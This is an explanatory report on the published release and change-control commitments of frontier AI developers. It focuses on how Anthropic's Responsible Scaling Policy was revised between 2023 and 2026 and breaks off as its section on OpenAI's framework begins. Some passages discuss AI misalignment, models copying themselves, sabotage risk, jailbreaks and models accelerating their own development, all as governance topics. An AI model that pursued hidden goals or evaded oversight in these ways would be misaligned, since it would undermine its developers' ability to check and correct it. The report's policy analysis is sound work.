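# Release and change-control commitments by frontier AI developers, and how others use them

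## What developers publish and who relies on it

Frontier AI developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, a dozen companies have published rules on how they test new models for severe risks, what protections must be in place before release, who gets access and in what order, and how they may later change the models or the rules themselves. Developers wrote the earliest rules voluntarily, and some have rewritten them several times.

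Other organisations still plan around these rules. A company that has built a product on a model wants to know how long the model will stay available. An official wants to know whether a dangerous model could reach the public, and a competing developer wants to know whether it will fall behind if it tests for another month. Each has to decide how far to rely on a published rule.

### The kinds of document

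A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests a model for severe risks and what must be in place before it develops the model further or releases it. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks consist largely of if-then rules, which require a set of safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as refusals, filters, monitoring, limits on access, or protection of the model's files against theft.

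*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, collects excerpts from the main frameworks, including OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give meaningful help to a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must add safeguards and may not deploy it until they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The threshold is fairly concrete, but the word "sufficiently" leaves OpenAI a good deal of discretion. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly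 dangerous new kind of threat. For such a model, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Not every framework includes conditions for withholding a model. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had provisions for updating the framework.

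A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, covered the model's weaknesses, such as convincing but false text and advice on illicit acts, and OpenAI's work to prepare the model for release. These reports can now be as long as a book. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners because of its hacking ability, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Developers make their promises in the framework, and most of the public evidence that they kept them is in the card. Because the developer also writes the card, it is at best a partial check on those promises.

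Release terms determine who may use a model and how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, arranges the options on a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people can use it through an app, send it requests from their own software, or adjust it with extra training. At the open end, anyone can download the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, and run a copy. In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps, from a few vetted users to the public, with a review between steps. A developer can close an app or cut off a customer but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so any rule on open-weight models has to apply before release.

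A developer can alter or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers at any time, even while customers are using it. Change control is the procedure for proposing, reviewing, approving and announcing changes to a model or to the rules that govern it. It leaves a modest public record of version notices, retirement notices and changelogs. A version notice identifies a snapshot, a fixed, dated version of a model that customers can keep calling until the developer retires it. A retirement notice gives the date when that access ends. A changelog is a running list of what the developer altered and when.

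Frameworks have version histories too. METR's index *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them from 2026. A quotation from the policy is of little use without a version number. Developers may also publish a separate compliance framework, which sets out the practices that the law requires them to publish and follow.

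### How the documents spread

The White House obtained voluntary commitments, a forerunner of the frameworks, from seven companies in July 2023 and eventually from fifteen. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists eight pledges, ranging from product safety to public reporting. In the first round, they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Also in 2023, METR proposed a more detailed type of policy, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks; four more joined later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least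 twelve. Nearly all of that growth had happened by March, when METR counted twelve companies; it counted the same twelve in December.

Six signatories, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had no framework in December 2025, according to METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different sort. The change since then has been longer frameworks from companies that already had one. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparative grading of developers by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The institute judged that these frameworks have "weak teeth".

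### Three readers and three kinds of conflict

An operator is a company or public body that runs a developer's model or builds a product on it, and it is concerned that the model may change or be withdrawn. If an insurer spends three months testing a claims-sorting tool on one snapshot and the developer then retires the snapshot, the insurer has to repeat much of that testing on the replacement. If the developer instead alters the model without notice, the insurer may not learn that its results no longer hold. An operator can avoid both problems by downloading an open-weight model and keeping the copy, but it then gives up automatic repairs. The developer of a hosted model can send a repair to every user at once, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the developer of an open-weight model has no guarantee that anyone will install one. An operator can reasonably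 want a published rule to provide notice of changes and a period in which the old version still works.

Regulators need to know whether a developer is managing the risk and whether they can check this. Publication only partly meets that need. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, compared state and international rules on frontier AI and found that developers often publish their safety protocols in redacted form. Where commitments are purely voluntary, a regulator may have no standing to ask for more. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 comparison of AI governance schemes, found no forum where developers must justify their safety decisions, and judged that the voluntary commitments failed four of its six criteria. This is changing in some places. METR (2026) gave August 2026 as the date when the European Union's AI Office would start enforcing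 the EU's duties on developers of the largest models.

A developer wants to know whether its rivals will hold back if it does. A company that delays a release to finish its tests gives up revenue and perhaps customers, and it can bear this more easily if it expects its competitors to delay too. But developers also face strong pressure not to hold back. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the market rewards others for following, because competitors can undercut a company that spends more on safety work. Some developers have addressed this worry by adding a competitor clause to their frameworks, which makes their own duties depend on what rivals do.

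Conflict here covers disputes between developers and operators over access, terms of use or changes to a model; enforcement fights between developers and regulators; and racing or retaliation among rivals. Criticism from the press or researchers counts only if it leads to one of these. A single government can be involved in two of these conflicts at once, as a regulator and as an aggrieved customer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 2 June 2026 a US executive order asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Three days later, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

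Published rules could reduce such conflict by letting people predict what a developer will do, which would prevent disputes that start from a wrong guess. They can do much less about disputes in which the two sides understand each other but want different things.

### When a promise informs

Whether a published rule is useful for prediction depends on who would have been willing to publish it. In the discouraging case, which economists call "cheap talk", the sender faces no penalty for lying and the listener cannot verify the message. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can stay silent but cannot lie. Most real statements fall between the two.

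MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture notes explain that every game of cheap talk has a "babbling equilibrium", an outcome in which the messages carry no information. This is the only possible outcome if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. A developer asking a regulator to allow a release is close to that position, since a careless developer wants permission as much as a careful one does. Messages that are free to send can still carry information when the two sides' interests partly coincide. This is probably why an operator can largely trust a developer's notice that it is retiring a model, because neither gains if the operator's product breaks without warning. A promise to hold back a profitable model is not backed by a shared interest of this kind.

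Something else has to make it believable, and the usual candidate is a penalty or an expense. The political scientist James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a state's leaders can make a statement credible. They can tie their hands, by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs, by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. A developer ties its hands when it publicly announces that it will not release a model above a certain threshold, and it loses little so long as it keeps its word. It sinks costs when it builds a testing laboratory, because the money is gone whether or not it later heeds the tests. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but they then run a greater risk of war, because the threat of punishment makes it harder for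 them to back down.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender takes a loss and in whether that loss depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two differences gives four mechanisms. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

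| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only on breaking the promise | Public commitments to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
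| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost by keeping the promise | Investment in more interpretable models |

A safety framework belongs mainly in the top row, and Quek's experiments give a reason to be cautious about it. He tested how much each mechanism made a signal more believable. Tied hands raised credibility when the cost of backing down was high, but did no better than a costless statement when it was low. Sunk and installment costs followed the same pattern, and only reducible costs helped even when they were small. Quek studied signals between states, so the result applies to companies only by analogy. Still, it suggests that a promise a developer could break at little cost should not persuade anyone.

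A case study in the CSET brief compares OpenAI's publication of a detailed GPT-4 system card with Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude. The authors thought the system card had largely failed as a sign of commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had hurried to respond to ChatGPT, and Google had set up a "green lane" to get products through review faster. Anthropic held Claude back until another company had released something similarly capable, and so gave up possible revenue. The authors classed this as an "installment cost" and judged that it made Anthropic's commitments more credible. Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board when the brief appeared. Outsiders can see that a company delayed a release, but they have to rely mostly on the company's own account of why.

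A commitment can also lose credibility over time. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a credible commitment as a pledge that its audience believes the maker will uphold, and they identify two ways this can happen. The gains from breaking the pledge may grow until they exceed any penalty the maker originally accepted, or the maker's intentions may change, for instance under new leadership. They write about the United States and its adversaries, but the same problems can arise at an AI company, whose next model may be worth many times its last and whose leadership can change within a week.

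A calculation with invented figures shows how much a promise's value as evidence depends on who would make it. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers would hold back a model their own tests had shown to be unsafe, and the other 50 would release it. Without further information, the chance that a given developer would hold back is 50%. Now suppose all 50 careful developers promise vaguely to act responsibly, and so do 45 of the careless ones, because such a promise is easy to make. Of the 95 developers who promised, 50 would hold back an unsafe model, so hearing the promise raises the estimate from 50% to about 53%.

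Next, suppose the promise on offer is specific and outsiders can check it. Some careful developers will decline to bind themselves that tightly, so only 40 of the 50 sign. Far fewer careless ones dare to, say 10 of the 50. Now 40 of the 50 signatories would hold back, and the estimate rises to 80%. In general the odds that a developer is careful are multiplied by a ratio:

odds after the promise = odds before × (share of careful developers who promise ÷ share of careless developers who promise)

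The ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, for the vague promise and 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, for the specific one. A developer that refuses the specific promise has only a 20% chance of being careful, so silence becomes informative too.

The gain is fragile. If the specific promise has an easy way out and 30 careless developers sign it instead of 10, the estimate falls from 80% to 57%. The estimate also depends on how many developers were careful to begin with. If only 20 of the 100 were, the original specific promise would raise it from 20% to 50%, which is a large improvement but still only even odds.

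### Four questions for every case

The key factor is therefore how many careless developers a rule would deter from signing it. Four questions about any published rule help to estimate this number.

A specific rule identifies a test, a result and a consequence, so it excludes much more conduct than "We will take appropriate care," which excludes almost none. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

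Outsiders may be unable to check whether a developer has kept even a precise promise if only the developer sees the test results. Independent audits would help, but the institute found that these were also missing in some cases.

A careless developer has little reason not to make a commitment if it can revise that commitment alone, shortly before it would constrain the developer. A reader should check who must approve a revision, how much notice they give, and whether the old text stays available for comparison.

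A developer that breaks a voluntary framework mainly risks its reputation with customers, staff and officials, and the damage depends on how many of them notice. Legislation can add to the consequences. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write and publish a framework and to comply with it, so a developer that breaks its own commitments can also be breaking the law.

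## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The company originally promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind, but the current version, 3.4, contains no such general promise. The revisions show which of the 2023 rules lasted and how much warning readers had that the others would not.

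### The 2023 design

Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023 and covered only catastrophic risks, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by a model (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for plainly harmless systems, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the models of the day, including Anthropic's Claude 2, which could provide some dangerous information, but too unreliably to be of much use to an attacker. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later.

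Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly security against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level, because a stolen model could do harm even if the company never released it. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model. For ASL-3, these included a test in which world-class experts spent many hours trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model, and every attempt had to fail.

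Anthropic therefore promised to pause training, delay release, or both if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to protect them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement on the British government's proposals, described the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

To get enough warning to stop in time, Anthropic planned to test a model whenever its "effective compute" grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in technique, so it rises with better methods as well as more chips. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that its tests would show warning signs well before a model became dangerous.

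Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the alarm should sound at 10. A model that passes its tests at 9 units is tested again at 36, after a fourfold increase, and sets off the alarm while still well short of 60. With a threefold buffer, the alarm would sound at 20, and a model that passed at 19 would not be tested again until 76, when it would already be dangerous. The buffer therefore had to be larger than the gap between tests.

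Version 1.0 also promised that a future version would define ASL-4, along with tests for it, before Anthropic first trained an ASL-3 model. Rules for the next generation of models would then always be written in advance.

### The shortfalls of the first year

When version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed version 1.0. It listed four failures to meet the letter of the policy:

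- It had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some of its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which the text arguably required.
- Some evaluations had left out basic ways of getting a model to perform at its best, such as asking it to reason step by step.
- In one area of risk, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer.

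Anthropic judged that all four failures posed minimal risk. The delay was trivial, but weak testing methods can make a model look further from a threshold than it is. The missing buffer was the most serious failure because the promise to pause depended on early warning. Anthropic explained that it could not confidently predict the size of a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

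Anthropic then changed several rules it had struggled to meet. Version 2.0 extended the interval between evaluations to six months and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts. Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a capability threshold, whereas before the model had to pass tests named in advance. Signs of self-replication would lead to further testing and faster preparation instead of automatically triggering ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and new reports to inform its decisions on capabilities and safeguards.

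Some of this was sensible. Anthropic found that the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to run frequent evaluations instead of improving them, and two careful tests a year may well be more useful than four rushed ones. The company also deserves credit for disclosing failures that outsiders could hardly have discovered. It drew two lessons, that it should track compliance better and that its policies needed more flexibility. But given the second lesson, a reader in late 2024 could reasonably expect Anthropic to loosen a rule that proved hard to follow.

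### Claude Opus 4 and the undefined fourth level

In Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic replaced its promise to define ASL-4 in advance with a commitment to reconsider all the capability thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into levels, so requiring the next level to be defined in advance would add needless complexity. The changelog states that Anthropic had dropped the old commitment, but the summary on Anthropic's policy web page mentioned only the replacement.

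On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the threats it covered. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders acting under a state's control. Anthropic argued that the biological threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model.

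Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had applied them. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested a user might be able to synthesise "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu". Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out the danger, though it had not established that the model needed them.

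That day, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a report in the newsletter Obsolete, pointed out that Anthropic was treating a model as ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4 in the way it had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered tests for warning signs, which the policy still lacked. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, citing its formal amendment procedure.

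Anthropic was right that it had not breached the policy in force on 22 May, because it had removed the relevant promise 52 days earlier. The episode also includes the clearest case of Anthropic keeping its word. It had said it would have ASL-3 safeguards ready before releasing a model that needed them, and it used them without waiting for proof that the model did. Yet anyone who had read only the 2023 text would have been wrong about the fourth level and probably about how strong the third level's security would be. The original promise was also due by training rather than release, and a model released in late May had probably been in training before Anthropic removed the promise at the end of March.

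### What version 3.0 changed

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching another threshold. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to produce an affirmative case explaining how it had mitigated the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

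Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund note that the new version dropped the entry-level threshold and the required affirmative case. It kept one threshold for automated research, corresponding to the higher of the old policy's two. A model would reach it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

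Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy a "public commitment" not to build or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The most important change in Version 3.0 was the removal of this language. Williams and Freund observe that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining commitments.

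Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry instead of the old safety levels, and separates them from the company's own plans. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining at least its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Protection against theft by the most capable states appears only as a recommendation to all developers. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not weaken any existing safeguard. The change affects stronger safeguards that future models might need. A separate appendix makes some of Anthropic's duties depend on what its competitors do.

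Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). In the policy, Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It may revise them, but says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it.

Early results on the roadmap are fairly good. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched its planned long-shot security projects and completed an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company also met a goal on jailbreaks in October, almost three months before the target date. The goal was to build a system that could find at least as many serious weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. In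 February, Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would succeed. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, but it fixed both the comparison and the date beforehand, so failure would have been visible.

The other main addition is a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Under the old policy, readers mostly learned whether a model had crossed a threshold. Now Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the remaining danger. If a report relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable, must both approve it.

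External review is required only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated research threshold. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal ties to anyone at the company. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish criticism as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

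### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer definition of the automated research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Trust may request external reviews, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings |
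| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons; revised rules for reporting on single models between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Automated research threshold revised again; a smaller guaranteed readership for unredacted Risk Reports; a duty to disclose each redaction |

Some of these changes tightened the policy. Version 3.2, for example, let the Trust order an outside review for the first time. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must tell the public when it has removed something from a Risk Report, but it now has to show the full text to only 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

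The automated research threshold caused the most trouble. Version 3.1 clarified that, to meet it, AI would have to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not merely the productivity of researchers. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of that progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling every researcher's output could produce much less than that if, for instance, they were all waiting for the same chips.

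Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to reach in one respect. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, and AI's help only brings it back to that rate, the doubling does not count. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might simply continue. This reading is defensible, but it was the third time in five months that Anthropic had redefined the threshold, and its models were then approaching it.

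### Who can change the policy, and who can report a breach

The amendment procedure has barely changed since 2023. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Trust, which cannot veto it. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give advance notice. It keeps earlier versions online, and for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 its web page also has a redline, a copy with the edits marked. The complete rewrite had no redline on a copy of the page from July 2026.

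The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who propose changes to the policy, also give final approval to Risk Reports and decide whether the assessment is good enough to proceed.

Between formal reviews, staff are the main check on this arrangement. An employee can report a suspected breach, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive outside that officer's chain of command. If the complaint concerns the officer, the employee must also be able to report it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It must notify the board promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public. In March 2026, it posted an expanded procedure that also lets staff make informal inquiries about a possible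 breach.

Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic (2026) defended version 3.0 by comparing what it had hoped for in 2023 with what had happened. Among other successes, it said that its engineers had built better filters for dangerous content because they had to meet the ASL-3 standard, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

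However, Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but evidence this uncertain was unlikely to persuade them.

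Anthropic also doubted that it could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

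The policy itself mainly cites a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. According to Williams and Freund, he also thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely. Part of the justification was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause.

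The collective action argument does not explain Anthropic's change of mind well. The company had considered the problem in 2023 and reached the opposite conclusion. A footnote in version 1.0 ruled out using other companies' dangerous models to excuse its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic also conceded in 2026 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals pressed ahead, had not yet arisen. Since 2023 it had learned that thresholds are hard to measure, that the strongest security may be out of one company's reach, and that governments move slowly, which are better reasons for a change.

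Karnofsky's word "implied" also understates the original commitment, because version 1.0 stated in bold type that Anthropic committed to pause. The commitment later became more conditional. At first, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. From version 2.0, a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent protection had passed a threshold or was about to. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle, but they fault Anthropic for not correcting the many people who thought the pause was binding.

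Their own opinion of the rewrite was "rather negative" at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They still thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of alarm, whereas a report admitting high risk, published alongside a release, would attract much less attention. They also worried that other developers would copy the weaker promise without the new reporting. But they thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise that Anthropic would not follow.

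That last judgement is persuasive but incomplete, because Anthropic had options other than keeping or dropping the pause promise. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have guaranteed minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Either commitment would have given outsiders something firm to check in place of the promise Anthropic removed, without requiring rivals to cooperate.

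### What the 2023 text allowed

Anyone who relied on version 1.0 had notice that it could change. Anthropic wrote that it would update the policy periodically, correcting existing levels as well as adding new ones. Its board could approve any amendment after consulting the Trust, and no outsider had to agree. A careful reader should therefore have taken every rule as a statement of what the current board intended.

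But the same text gave readers good reason to expect stability. Anthropic predicted that most updates would be incremental and called the ASL-3 measures "difficult, binding constraints". The conditions it described for substantial loosening were an extreme emergency, consultation with governments and a public explanation. Anthropic explained the February 2026 rewrite publicly but did not claim that there was an emergency. It used the ordinary amendment procedure, which could achieve the same result without one, so the strict wording of the emergency clause gave readers very little protection.

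The sixfold buffer lasted 13 months, the promise to define the fourth level 18 months and the pause promise 29 months. Anthropic still commits to the ASL-3 deployment safeguards, which it had described in detail and was already preparing in 2023. The pause, by contrast, would have mattered most for models whose safeguards Anthropic had not yet defined or costed. An insurer or regulator reading the policy in 2023 could reasonably have relied on the detailed measures for the next generation of models, but the policy was a much weaker guide for a rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's restraint three years later.

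### What the Risk Reports have delivered

Anthropic issued its first Risk Report alongside version 3.0 and another in August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains much more argument than a list of test results would. Its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, rests on eight numbered claims. For example, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. If they did, it thinks its defences would be only "somewhat likely" to limit catastrophic harm. The report lists ways the analysis could be wrong, including models having stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes. It also covers an unreleased system, identified only as Model 2, which outsiders could not otherwise have assessed.

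METR reviewed the report's section on automated research, using a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

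A companion study measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR estimated the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The policy's threshold is a doubling, so the best estimate was just below the threshold, and the interval extended well above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold looked "already crossed".

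Readers can check only part of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers accelerate too. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

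Anthropic warned in a stock market filing that it might soon meet the threshold. The Romanian news site Playtech dates the filing to 2 November in *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, five days after METR's reports, it filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

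The declaration gives some support to the argument about bad incentives. Anthropic announced that it had met its most serious research threshold under a policy that no longer tied the announcement to a general duty to pause. It did so in a document where a false statement can bring legal penalties. It is impossible to know whether Anthropic would have done the same under version 2.2. METR may also have influenced the announcement, since it was an informed outsider that had already published a view on the same question.

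Anthropic's obligations now are less clear. Its plans for this threshold include the long-shot security projects, comprehensive logging of critical AI development work, and Risk Reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside party. However, the detailed clause on compulsory review applies to a report that covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met based on a trend, but says its newest released model probably falls short.

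## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Anthropic changed its promises by publishing new versions of its policy. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it instead left the text of its Preparedness Framework unchanged and announced that one of the rules had a narrower meaning than readers might think. Critics accused OpenAI of breaking the rule and thereby violating a California law that had taken effect the month before.

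### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests for three kinds of dangerous ability, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability qualifies only if OpenAI can measure it and describe a plausible way it could lead to severe harm. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or irreversible.

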